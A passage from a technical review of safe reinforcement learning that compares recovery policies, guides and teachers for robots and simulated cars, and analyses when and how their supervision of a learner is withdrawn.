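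Go1 remained partly dependent on the recovery policy, which was still acting on about 5% of steps after 16 million steps of training. Switching it off reduced the learner's return by 11%, and the robot then fell in 39% of episodes, even though each lasted only ten seconds. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a gait that cannot stay inside such a tight region. When they later ran the saved Go1 policies alone, $\beta$ was about 3%, too high for the bound to be informative. On Ant, $\beta$ was about 0.02% and the bound held, allowing a loss of 48 when the measured gap was about 9.

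Daneshmand and colleagues call the recovery policy a permanent fallback and do not propose removing it. They credit it with limiting the falls on Go1. Their tests without the policy measure how much the learner still relies on it.

### How fast to enlarge the region

Daneshmand and colleagues compared four schedules on Ant, again with $d_{\max} = 0.56$ and ten runs each.

| Schedule | Reward | Falls in training |
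|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,938 | 1,058 |
| Logarithmic (fast at first, then slow) | 3,055 | 1,120 |
| Four steps | 1,601 | 5,796 |
| Constant at the full radius | 305 | 30,305 |

The two smooth schedules tied. The stepped schedule had more than five times as many falls, perhaps because each jump gave the learner control of a wide band of unfamiliar states at once. The constant schedule is of limited use as a comparison because, at its radius, the recovery policy can never catch a collapsing Ant. The learner was therefore practically unsupervised from the start, and its results were close to PPO's.

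When the researchers held the radius at 0.1, the Ant robot fell only 4 times during training but earned a reward of just 990. Ant receives a bonus of 1 for each step it stays up, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so it had probably learned to stand still. With larger constant radii, it fell thousands of times and still earned far less than with the growing region. On HalfCheetah, too, no constant radius combined a high reward with few falls.

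The result was different on Go1, where a constant radius of 0.075 gave about the same reward as the growing region (5,409 against 5,509) with fewer than half the falls (390 against 830). The way the scheme measures distance on this robot may explain this. A level Go1 counts as fallen when its body sinks 8 cm below normal height, which is a distance of only 0.08. With a radius of 0.075, the supervisor steps in just before that point. The growing region's radius passes 0.08 about a fifth of the way through training, and after that the robot can fall this way without leaving the region. A better measure of distance might therefore have helped more than a better schedule.

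These comparisons cover reward and falls during training. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test learners from the different schedules with recovery switched off, so it is unknown whether a smooth schedule also produces a learner that is safer when acting alone. They also did not suddenly remove the recovery policy from a learner trained in a small region, which would be the closest parallel to Carr and colleagues' experiment with shields.

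All four schedules enlarge the region on a timetable, even if the learner has stopped improving. Other methods set the region using an estimate of danger. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the safe region as the states to which a learned safety function gives a positive value. When a cart balancing a pole was rewarded for moving in one direction, the region grew first in that direction. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the learner explore but return control to a cautious policy when pessimistic predictions from a learned model of the robot's motion make this necessary. They prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning.

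*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested a learned trigger on real hardware. A robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector, and a recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations took over when a network predicted danger or its prediction was too uncertain. Three-hour training sessions averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 56 for a standard method without recovery. In the run that Shithil and Liu plot, the intervention rate fell. The thresholds for a takeover never changed, so the decline reflects learning rather than withdrawal, as with Zhou and colleagues' filter. Shithil and Liu don't say whether the recovery policy was off when they tested the final learner.

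### When a recovery policy is worse than none

Enlarging the region works only if the recovery policy can rescue the robot. Ant's recovery policy was the weakest of the three, partly because its training had penalised strong movements. Daneshmand and colleagues replayed it from the states in which one SafeExplorer learner had left the region, and it prevented a fall in 91% of cases. For a learner trained without imitation, which had left the region twice as often, it prevented a fall in only 70%. The comparison covers only one run of each, but it is consistent with the idea that imitation steered the learner towards states from which this recovery policy could rescue it.

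On a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, Daneshmand and colleagues varied only the quality of the recovery policy. They tested each candidate policy on 200 states from which the robot would almost certainly fall if nothing controlled it, and counted how often the policy kept it from falling.

| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward in training | Reward with recovery off |
|---|---|---|---|
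| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 | 861 |
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 | 260 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 | 40 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 | 41 |

The two weaker policies caused about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy, and the learners hardly learned anything. A policy that succeeds 72% of the time still allows many falls, because an early learner repeatedly leaves a small region. If each rescue succeeded independently at these rates, a robot that needed ten rescues would survive them all 74% of the time with the best policy and 4% with the 72% one. The recovery policy also takes over after small deviations that the learner might have corrected itself. With the weaker policies, the robot fell about every 70 steps, so the learner had little chance to practise.

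Daneshmand and colleagues recommend grading a recovery policy in this way before training on the task begins. The test requires few resources, and in this study it predicted the outcome, whereas the reward from the recovery policy's training did not.

On Walker2D, even the learner trained with the best recovery policy still depended on it. With recovery off, the learner's reward fell from 636 to 260, less than a third of what PPO learners earned alone. The region in which it acted alone had stayed small, extending about a quarter of the way from normal posture to a fall, and the recovery policy was still acting on 27% of steps late in training. Other runs used a much larger region and a cruder measure of distance. Those learners earned about 1,000 alone, slightly more than the PPO learners, but they fell 33,840 times during training because the recovery policy seldom took over in time to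 prevent a fall.

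## Tying a teacher's withdrawal to the learner's record

A designer can measure the learner during training and withdraw the teacher's support only when the learner does well, rather than on a fixed timetable as SafeExplorer does. This may not be safer, because the teacher contributes to the learner's record and some measures improve simply because the teacher does less.

### A guide that plays the opening of each episode

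*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method of this kind. A *guide*, an existing policy that does the task passably, controls the first $h$ steps of every episode, and the learner controls the rest. Over training, $h$ shrinks to zero. If the guide needs 100 steps and the designer chooses ten stages, the learner first controls the last 10 steps, then the last 20, and eventually the whole episode.

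The method is meant to help the learner find rewards. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, with a reward only at the end. Random play succeeds about once in a million episodes. If the guide makes the first 19 choices, the learner succeeds in half its episodes, and each later stage adds only one choice to learn. Uchendu and colleagues prove that the data needed by a simplified version grows polynomially with the length of the task, while simple random exploration can need exponentially more. The proof assumes that the guide visits the states an optimal policy would visit.

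Progress through the stages depends on performance. In the maze tasks, the researchers evaluated the policy every 10,000 steps and averaged the last five scores. The learner moved to the next stage if this average was close enough to the best earlier one. Withdrawing help is a hard way to inflate this score, because the score drops if the learner is given ten more steps that it can't handle. It stays high only if the learner has learned to do the guide's part.

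A second version picks $h$ at random in every episode, regardless of the learner's progress. Waiting for good performance helped a lot compared with this random version in some settings and not at all in others. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze after pre-training on 100,000 steps of data, the version that waited scored 86.7, the random version 56.2, and ordinary fine-tuning 32.8. With a million steps of pre-training data, the version that waited scored 91.1 and the random version 87.8. On a simulated grasping task with 2,000 demonstrations, the random version did slightly better (57% success against 52%).

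The researchers also varied how close the learner had to come to the best average. Tolerances of 0% and 5% led to average scores of about 70, while a tolerance of 15% led to about 54. The researchers suggest that the loosest setting moved the learner on before it had mastered a stage. That is plausible, but each setting had only one run, and scores at the same tolerance differed by as much as 29 points.

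Changing the guide's share also changes the states from which the learner starts. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that such changes can disrupt training and undo what the current policy has learned.

Jump-starting is not a safety method. The guide never steps in after it hands over control, and the learner takes over the episode from back to front, regardless of the dangers in each part. If the ledge is near the robot's starting point, the learner does not walk along it until late in training, and the guide will not step in to prevent a fall.

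### A guide that fades as the learner becomes safe

SaGui, short for "safe guide", applies a similar idea to safety. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents do little harm. It receives a safety cost and a bonus for moving around, but no task reward. It then protects a learner whose task was not part of the guide's training.

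The guide influences the learner's reward as well as its actions. The reward becomes

$$r'' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\beta$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the algorithm raises while the learner's estimated cost is above the limit and lowers while it is below. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.05 for an action the guide would choose 90% of the time and 2.3 for one it would choose 1% of the time. Once $\beta$ has fallen to 0.01, the penalty for the second action is only about 0.05, so the learner can largely ignore the guide.

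The estimate behind $\beta$ comes from a critic network that predicts the cost the learner would incur if it acted alone, so a low cost during training does not automatically lower $\beta$. The prediction is still uncertain, because the guide supplies part of the data, and the data may include little of what the learner would do after a mistake.

Yang, Simão and colleagues compared two ways of sharing control between the guide and the learner. Under *linear decay*, the probability that the guide acts falls steadily on a set schedule. Under *control-switch*, the learner starts every episode, and after the first step that incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. This rule stays the same throughout training, so the guide acts less only if the learner incurs costs in fewer episodes or later in them.

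In tests on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each, control-switch kept training within the cost limit from start to finish on all three, while linear decay exceeded the limit on the two harder tasks. This counts against the timetable, but the two methods differ in more than timing. Linear decay also gives the learner little practice early on, and it assigns control by chance, so the guide may not be in control when something goes wrong.

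A cleaner comparison changed only the weight on the guide's advice. On the simplest task, with one hazard, the researchers kept the weight fixed, lowered it on a timetable, or tied it to the learner's safety through $\beta$. Control-switch kept training about equally safe in all three cases, but the learner reached a high reward sooner when the weight depended on its safety.

The same study shows why safe training is a poor sign that a learner is ready to act alone. In EGPO, a rival method, an expert that already knew the task intervened during training. Training stayed safe throughout, but the learner's own policy was unsafe. A rule that withdrew the expert after a long run of safe training would have withdrawn it too early. The researchers found this by testing the learner alone for 100 episodes after every round of training. SaGui's learner, trained with control-switch, did become safe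 in these tests.

### A takeover threshold that follows the intervention rate

SRATRL, the method in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (June 2026), extends control-switch to highway lane changes and makes the trigger movable. The learner chooses whether to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The cost measures how closely its car follows, or is followed by, another vehicle:

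$$c = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{1.2\text{ s} \times \text{speed}}\Big)$$

At 20 m/s, the cost is zero at gaps of 24 m or more and rises to 0.5 at 12 m. When the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. With $\tau = 0.2$, the teacher takes over when the gap drops below 19.2 m.

After each epoch of 4,000 steps, the algorithm moves the threshold:

$$\tau_{e+1} = \text{clip}\big(\tau_e + \kappa\,(r^* - \hat r_e),\; 0,\; \tau_{\max}\big)$$

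Here $\hat r_e$ is the intervention rate, counted in steps and averaged over several recent epochs. The reference rate $r^*$ determines whether the threshold rises or falls, and $\kappa$ sets how far it moves. The experiments used $\kappa = 0.5$.

Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ and $r^* = 0.05$. If the teacher drove on 3% of recent steps, the threshold rises by $0.5 \times 0.02$ to 0.21, and at 20 m/s the learner may come within 19.0 m of another vehicle before the teacher takes over. If the teacher drove on 20% of steps, the threshold falls by $0.5 \times 0.15$ to 0.125, and the minimum gap grows to 21 m. The threshold can fall much faster than it can rise. Because the intervention rate can't go below zero, the threshold never rises by more than 0.025 per epoch, but one very bad epoch could take it from 0.2 to zero.

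SRATRL also uses SaGui's penalty for actions the teacher would be unlikely to choose. It weights the teacher's steps by the importance sampling ratio (the learner's probability of the action divided by the teacher's), within set limits. For example, an action with probability 0.2 for the learner and 0.8 for the teacher gets a weight of 0.25.

### How loosening can look like progress

Raising the threshold makes the teacher drive less, even if the learner drives as before, and the lower intervention rate then raises the threshold again. When the rate is above $r^*$, the rule lowers the threshold, which makes the teacher drive more and lowers the threshold further. The rule therefore pushes the intervention rate away from the reference rate.

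For example, suppose a learner has stopped improving and the teacher drives on a share $0.06 - 0.1\tau$ of its steps. At a threshold of $\tau = 0.2$, the rate is 4%, which is below the reference of 5%, so the threshold rises to 0.205. The rate then drops to 3.95%, and the next rise is slightly larger. If nothing else changes and $\tau_{\max}$ allows it, the threshold reaches 0.6 after about 33 epochs, and the teacher never drives again. If the same learner had started with $\tau = 0.05$, the rate would have been 5.5%, and the threshold would have fallen to zero in about 15 epochs. The starting threshold alone determines whether this learner ends up with no teacher or the strictest possible one.

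In real training, the learner usually improves. The threshold probably drops close to zero while the learner is making many mistakes, and stays there until the learner needs help on fewer than 5% of steps. That first success is meaningful because the learner achieved it under a strict threshold. The later loosening partly sustains itself, and reverses only if the learner becomes so much worse that it needs help on more than 5% of steps even under the more lenient threshold.

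Counting steps also distorts the record, because learners that make equally many mistakes can get different counts. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps and that the learner triggers a takeover in 10% of them. If the takeovers happen at step 20, the teacher drives on 8% of all steps and the threshold falls. If they happen at step 80, the teacher drives on 2% and the threshold rises.

Crashes make this distortion worse. A crash ends the episode, so a mistake that leads to a crash on the next step adds almost nothing to the teacher's driving time, while a mild mistake early in an episode adds a lot. A learner that makes sudden, severe mistakes could therefore have a lower intervention rate than one that makes harmless mistakes.

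### Measuring the learner against a fixed standard

A signal that does not depend on the current takeover threshold would prevent most of these errors. The simplest is the share of episodes in which the cost passes a fixed level, such as 0.2. As long as the takeover threshold is at or above 0.2, the learner is still driving when the cost first passes that level, so the mistake is counted even if the teacher then takes over. Counting episodes also removes the difference between early and late takeovers.

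If the rule simply replaced $\hat r$ with this fixed count, a learner that always stayed just below the reference rate would still get a looser threshold every epoch. A better rule would loosen the threshold only when the count has fallen since the threshold last changed. The learner in the example above has stopped improving, so its count would stay level and its threshold would stay at 0.2.

This count covers close following, which is only a warning sign for crashes. To measure crashes, the designer has to switch the teacher off for some episodes, preferably in a simulator. If crashes are rare, the tests need many episodes, because a learner that crashes in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 without crashing. On a real car, the tests would also expose the learner to the danger the teacher was there to prevent.

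A cost critic like SaGui's could estimate the learner's own cost between tests. SRATRL already trains a cost critic and adjusts the teacher's penalty with a safety multiplier, but it bases the takeover threshold on the intervention rate alone.

The paper's theoretical result does not solve the problem either. It bounds the difference between the return of the mixed policy and that of the teacher:

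$$|J_{\text{mix}} - J_{\text{teacher}}| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\omega)\, R_{\max}\sqrt{-\ln \delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, $\delta$ is the smallest probability the learner gives to any action, and $\omega$ is the share of the disagreement between teacher and learner that occurs while the teacher is driving. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is informative only if $\omega$ is above about 99.7%. The bound weakens as the teacher withdraws and does not cover the learner driving alone.

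### The lane-changing results

The SRATRL experiments compared the full method with versions that kept the teacher's intervention setting fixed. These are the results in medium traffic, along with those of the teacher alone and of a learner that never had a teacher.

| Policy tested | Crash ratio | Average cost | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SRATRL | 0.01 | 0.11 | 21.80 |
| Fixed intervention | 0.06 | 0.28 | 19.27 |
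| Fixed intervention, no teacher penalty | 0.21 | 0.44 | 19.37 |
| Fixed intervention, no penalty or weighting | 0.39 | 0.75 | 20.09 |
| Teacher alone | 0.01 | 0.25 | 18.82 |
| Trained without a teacher (SAC-Lag) | 0.08 | 1.69 | 20.76 |

The paper gives the same figures for full SRATRL and for the final learner's own policy, which implies that the teacher was off during the tests.

In medium traffic, replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed one raised the crash ratio from 0.01 to 0.06 and more than doubled the cost. The crash ratio also rose in light traffic (from 0.01 to 0.07) and heavy traffic (from 0.02 to 0.09). However, each policy had only 100 test episodes per random seed, and the paper reports only that there were multiple seeds. With only one seed, the difference in medium traffic would be one crash against six, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time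 in eight. Similar results across several seeds would make the difference convincing.

Even a convincing difference would not show that responding to the learner works better than following a timetable, because the comparison was with a teacher that never withdrew. The result also depends on how well the researchers chose the fixed setting. A better test, which the SRATRL experiments did not include, would record how the threshold moved in one adaptive run, then replay those movements as a timetable for a new learner. If the new learner did equally well, the benefit would come from gradual loosening rather than from responding to the learner's record.

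The lower rows of the table suggest that what the learner was taught mattered even more than when the teacher withdrew. With fixed intervention and neither the penalty nor the weighting, the learner crashed in 39% of tests, about five times as often as the learner that had no teacher. With fixed intervention and both the penalty and the weighting, it drove at nearly the teacher's speed but crashed six times as often as the teacher. It may have learned the teacher's pace without learning how to recover from dangerous situations, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

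The SRATRL paper also compares reference rates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. All four led to a low cost by the end of training, and 0.05 led to the highest reward. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or 125 epochs, so with $r^* = 0.001$ the threshold could rise by at most 0.06. The teacher hardly became more lenient and was close to permanent, so the low cost at that rate is unsurprising. The curves come from training with the teacher available, so they don't show which reference rate produced the safest learner.

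The same problem affects a comparison with EGPO. SRATRL's intervention rate fell faster and stayed lower, and the paper concludes that SRATRL's learner relied less on the teacher. The rising threshold may explain some of that difference. The final crash ratios in medium traffic, 0.01 for SRATRL and 0.03 for EGPO, are better evidence.

In a further test, the researchers placed the trained policies among vehicles that followed recorded paths from US Highway 101. SRATRL's crash ratio rose to 0.09, compared with 0.10 for fine-tuning the teacher's policy, 0.11 for EGPO, and 0.39 for SAC-Lag. The recorded vehicles could not brake or otherwise react to the learner's car, so real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes. Still, the learner's good record in simulated traffic did not carry over, and it had about one fewer crash per hundred episodes than the fine-tuned policy.

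### Fading the guidance while the filter stays the same

*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a driving study from October, also uses interventions to measure progress, but it keeps the supervisor's constraints the same throughout training. Its method, SOAR-Flow, starts with a policy trained on driving demonstrations. The policy proposes a nearby point for the car to head towards, and the supervisor, a safety filter, replaces any plan the car could not follow safely.

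Only the guidance fades. The learner trains to imitate the filter's corrections and to avoid actions that lead to corrections later. For the second part, a network predicts how much correction lies ahead:

$$P = (1-\gamma_P)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} \gamma_P^{\ell}\; \iota_{t+\ell}\Big]$$

The term $\iota$ is 1 on a step where the filter corrects the learner and 0 otherwise, so $P$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma_P = 0.9$, a correction on the current step adds 0.1 to $P$, and a correction ten steps later adds 0.035. Looking ahead helps in driving because a poor choice of speed or position can make a later correction unavoidable.

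The average prediction $\bar P$ also controls the weight $\lambda$ on the guidance:

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \text{clip}\big(\lambda_n + \eta\,(\bar P_n - \kappa_\lambda \lambda_n),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. If $\bar P$ stays constant, $\lambda$ settles at $\bar P / \kappa_\lambda$, provided this is below the maximum. With $\kappa_\lambda = 0.5$, an average of 0.10 gives a weight of 0.2, and an average of 0.01 gives 0.02.

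This rule avoids the main fault in SRATRL's rule. Lowering $\lambda$ does not change what the filter permits, so it cannot reduce the number of corrections unless the learner's behaviour changes. If the guidance fades too soon and the learner gets worse, corrections increase, and an accurate prediction will raise $\lambda$ again.

A different weakness of this method is that one network both trains the learner and measures its progress. The learner adjusts its actions to lower the predicted $P$, and it may find actions for which the prediction is too low. The guidance would then fade even though the learner had not improved. Setting $\lambda$ from the filter's actual corrections, which the system already records, would help prevent this.

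Li and colleagues tested their policies with the filter on and with it off. In both cases a tracking controller turned the learner's plan into steering and speed commands, so the learner never controlled the car entirely by itself. A safe arrival means the car reached its destination without colliding, leaving the road or incurring any other safety cost. The results below are averages over five training runs in simulation.

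| Method | Steps corrected, filter on | Safe arrivals, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 3.33% | 70.0% |
| Cal-QL | 5.25% | 88.0% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicted corrections | 1.98% | 91.6% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 2.68% | 96.0% |
| SOAR-Flow | 0.72% | 100.0% |

The full method did best on both measures, but the other rows show that a lower intervention rate does not always mean a safer policy. The imitation policy needed fewer corrections than Cal-QL, an established method for fine-tuning pre-trained policies, yet it arrived safely far less often when the filter was off. The filter was equally strict with both, so a changing threshold cannot explain this. A few rare corrections probably mattered more than many small ones.

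The researchers also trained a small uncrewed vehicle, using 24 human demonstrations followed by practice on two obstacle courses. With the filter off, it completed all test runs on both courses. On a corner with obstacles it had never trained on, it succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 90% for Gaussian-DSAC and 85% for the fixed controller. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 95% and 90% differ by one trial.

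These experiments support the method as a whole. They do not compare the adaptive weight with a constant one or with one that decreases on a fixed schedule, so it remains unknown how much adapting the weight helps.

### Limiting when and for how long an expert advises

A learner's own predictions can also trigger help. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, May 2026) describes a learner that controls a car's speed at junctions without traffic lights, using several networks that each predict the outcomes of its actions. An expert takes over if the networks disagree too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation, or if the bad outcomes they predict for the chosen action vary too widely, which suggests a risky one.

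"Too much" means above a set percentile of recent values. The threshold therefore adjusts as the learner's uncertainty changes, but this doesn't necessarily withdraw the expert. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, fewer than 10% of steps will exceed it while uncertainty is falling. Once uncertainty levels off, each measure will again exceed its threshold on about 10% of steps, even if the learner has become an excellent driver. The advice is guaranteed to end only because a budget limits the fraction of training during which the learner may receive it.

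The method also controls the length of each takeover. In the best version, the expert drives for five steps and then cannot take over again for another five. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that a single corrected step shows the learner too little of a manoeuvre, while unlimited advice makes it dependent. Takeovers and pauses of one step each brought no improvement over training without advice.

The researchers tested the learners on junctions they had not seen, always without the expert.

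| Advice during training | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 75% budget with early stopping | 72.1% | 59.3% |

The learner did worse with a 75% budget than with no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to reliance on the expert. All the learners trained for the same number of steps, so a larger budget also left less time for independent practice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Each setting had three training runs, with standard deviations of roughly three to nine percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

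Early stopping lets the learner end a takeover when it estimates a high enough probability that its own action is better than the expert's. The required probability falls with every step of the takeover. If it starts at 90% and shrinks by a tenth each step, it is 66% after three steps. The estimate comes from the learner's own networks, so an overconfident learner could end a takeover too soon. In these experiments, early stopping recovered most of what the 75% budget had lost. It made little difference with the 50% budget, where success in dense traffic was 71.4% with early stopping and 73.5% without it.

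A language model can also decide when help should stop. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to review a replay of the latest episode and decide whether the learner needs help in the next, and another to write a simple controller that provides it. The aim is faster exploration, not safety. The proof that the learner still reaches the best policy assumes that, from every state, the learner does at least as well with help as alone. The first model therefore has to stop the help when it starts to make the learner do worse. In the simpler tasks, the researchers also fixed in advance the periods when the model could intervene.

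Combining a timetable with a response to the learner makes sense when the right timetable is unknown. Abouelazm and colleagues found the 50% budget by training learners under several budgets and comparing them, which is easy in a simulator. Someone training a single physical robot can't repeat the training until the timetable is right, so they have more to gain from a rule that can correct a bad timetable.

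## Learning the sequence of supervisors from earlier learners

A designer who can train many learners can use the early ones to find out when to change the later ones' support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version of this idea called CISR. A teacher program trains one learner after another, each under a different rule for switching between reset controllers, and improves the rule based on how well the finished learners perform. In two simulated tasks, learners trained under the resulting rule had few or no accidents during training, and afterwards they performed about as well as, or better than, learners that had never had a supervisor. The teacher replaces one full-strength supervisor with another instead of gradually weakening the support, and all support stops at once when training ends.

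### A library of reset controllers

Turchetta and colleagues compare their method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Parents first fit training wheels, then follow on foot, ready to catch the child. Later they let the child ride freely in elbow and knee pads, and finally without them. They move on when the child does well with the current aid. Since each aid is enough to keep the child safe, the order affects only how fast and how well the child learns.

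CISR's teacher likewise has a fixed library of reset controllers. Controller $i$ consists of a set of trigger states $D_i$ and a reset distribution $T_i$, which gives the probability that a rescue puts the learner in each safe state. For the robot on the platform, one controller might act within 5 cm of the drop and put the robot back where it stood a moment earlier. Another might act at the same distance but send the robot back to the start.

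The teacher only has to run the controllers and measure progress. It doesn't need to know how to do the task, what the learner's reward is, or how the environment works. The controllers' designer, however, needs some knowledge of how the system moves near danger. The method also assumes that the controllers are unavailable after training, as with motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions in a laboratory. Turchetta and colleagues reason that a controller practical enough to use after training would probably be part of the robot already.

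While controller $i$ is on, the learner is in effect training in a different environment:

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s \notin D_i \\ T_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in D_i \end{cases}$$

Outside the trigger states, nothing changes. Inside them, the learner's action has no effect, the controller determines the next state, and the step earns a reward of zero. A rescue therefore costs the learner nothing directly, which is what made the ledge robot indifferent between stepping off the platform and stepping along it. CISR deals with this by limiting the number of rescues:

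$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_i\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{violations}] \le \kappa_i, \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{rescues}] \le \tau_i$$

Both limits apply to the average episode. The learner's algorithm enforces them with Lagrange multipliers, which put an adjustable penalty on each rescue.

### Two guarantees and their conditions

Suppose the real task allows an average of $\kappa$ violations per episode. The first proposition, *eventual safety*, concerns the learner after its supervisor is gone. If

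$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

then every policy that meets both limits with controller $i$ on also meets the real limit with it off.

This is because the same policy behaves with the same probabilities with and without the controller until it first enters a trigger state. Without the controller, an episode passes through a trigger state with probability at most $\tau_i$, because each such episode would have included at least one rescue with the controller on. Violations in episodes that never enter a trigger state have probability at most $\kappa_i$, because the controller would not have acted and the same violations would have happened with it on. A violation ends the episode, so there can be only one per episode, and the total is at most $\tau_i + \kappa_i$.

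For example, suppose the robot on the platform may fall in at most 5% of episodes, so $\kappa = 0.05$. If the controller catches every fall, the designer can set $\kappa_i = 0$. The condition then holds with $\tau_i = 0.04$. Even if the robot would have fallen without each rescue, it would fall in at most 4% of episodes on its own.

With $\tau_i = 0.10$, the condition fails. A policy that needs one rescue in every ten episodes is acceptable during training, and if each rescue prevented a fall, the robot would fall in 10% of episodes without the supervisor, twice the limit. But if only a third of the rescues prevented a fall, it would fall in about 3% of episodes, which is within the limit. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because it counts every rescue as a prevented fall.

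The guarantee covers only policies that meet the limits, and in practice a learner may not find one in the time available. A strict limit can also rule out the best policy. If the best route to the dock passes within 5 cm of the drop, where the supervisor steps in, a robot that is allowed no rescues has to take another route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a related method that penalises every action the supervisor overrides, with guarantees for both training and deployment. Its performance also depends on how often the supervisor would have interrupted the best policy.

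The second proposition, *learning safety*, concerns the training period. It requires that the trigger states include every unsafe state, and that no single step can take the learner from outside the trigger states into an unsafe one. Together, these conditions mean that the trigger states surround the unsafe states. If the robot can move at most 4 cm per step, a trigger 5 cm from the drop is enough, but if it can move 8 cm, it could go over in one step from 6 cm away without setting off the trigger.

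When both conditions hold and rescues always work, the learner cannot commit a violation, however bad its policy is. But SafeExplorer's rescues sometimes failed, even in simulation.

### How the teacher learns when to switch

Before each possible switch, the teacher tests the learner with the current controller on and measures the learner's average return and how far its rescue rate is above or below the limit. The teacher moves to the next controller when the return is above one threshold and the rescue measure is below another. Requiring both prevents a learner from advancing just by standing still.

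If the teacher may switch $K$ times, a complete rule contains $K+1$ choices of controller and two thresholds for each switch, or

$$(K+1) + 2K = 3K+1$$

numbers. Two switches require seven numbers and one switch requires four. The rule is small because testing it is expensive. Each test consists of training a learner from scratch and measuring its final return.

The teacher searches for good numbers with *Bayesian optimisation*, a standard method for expensive trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for any untested rule $x$ the model predicts a return $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next learner trains under the rule with the highest value of

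$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the search favours uncertain rules. Suppose the model predicts a return of 4.8 for one rule, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 4.5 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.5. If $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$, the scores are 5.2 and 5.5, so the teacher tries the second rule. A poor result would still be useful, because it would improve the model's later predictions.

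Choosing a rule this way protects against SRATRL's problem, in which loosening supervision can look like progress. CISR also measures the rescue rate under whichever controller is active, so a learner could advance too early. But that learner would then do badly in the final test, and the teacher would learn to avoid the rule that advanced it. The correction comes too late for that learner, because its training is over by the time the result arrives.

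The search takes a lot of training:

| | Frozen Lake | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Learners before the model's first choice | 10 | 40 (4 rules, 10 learners each) |
| Learners under rules chosen by the model | 20 | 100 (10 rules, 10 learners each) |
| Training steps per learner | 110,000 | 1.5 million |
| Total steps | 3.3 million | 210 million |

In Lunar Lander, results varied so much between learners that Turchetta and colleagues trained ten under each rule and averaged their returns. For a designer who needs only one trained lander, the search would take 140 times as much training as the lander itself.

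### Testing unfinished learners safely

The teacher needs to measure how well a learner performs, but testing an unfinished learner without a supervisor could cause the accidents that CISR is meant to prevent. The framework therefore includes a backup controller that meets the conditions for learning safety and stays on during tests. If the learner breaks the test's limits, the teacher receives a score of $-2TR_{\max}$, where $T$ is the length of the episode and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. In a task with 100 steps and a maximum reward of 6, the score would be −1,200, which is far below any return the learner could earn. The backup controller also makes the test stricter than the real task, so the test tends to underestimate what the learner could achieve.

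In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues scored each finished learner by its return in the original environment, with no supervisor or backup controller. This is a better test of what the teacher is trying to improve, but the search then involves accidents that the counts of training failures leave out.

These accidents could outnumber the ones in training. In Lunar Lander, learners with a single fixed controller had between 1.0 and 3.4 failures each during training. At those rates, the 140 learners in the search would have had roughly 140 to 480 failures in total. If each then attempted 100 landings alone and failed in 10% of them, the tests would add 1,400. One learner trained without a supervisor had about 1,229 failures. On real spacecraft, the search would therefore cause more crashes than it prevented if the designer wanted only one trained lander, but fewer if the designer wanted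 two. In a simulator the crashes don't matter, but there is also less need for a supervisor.

### Frozen Lake and the two kinds of reset

Frozen Lake is a 10-by-10 grid with many patches of open water. The learner sees the whole map and tries to reach a goal. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other otherwise. The reward is 6 for reaching the goal and -0.01 for every other move. Falling into the water ends the episode.

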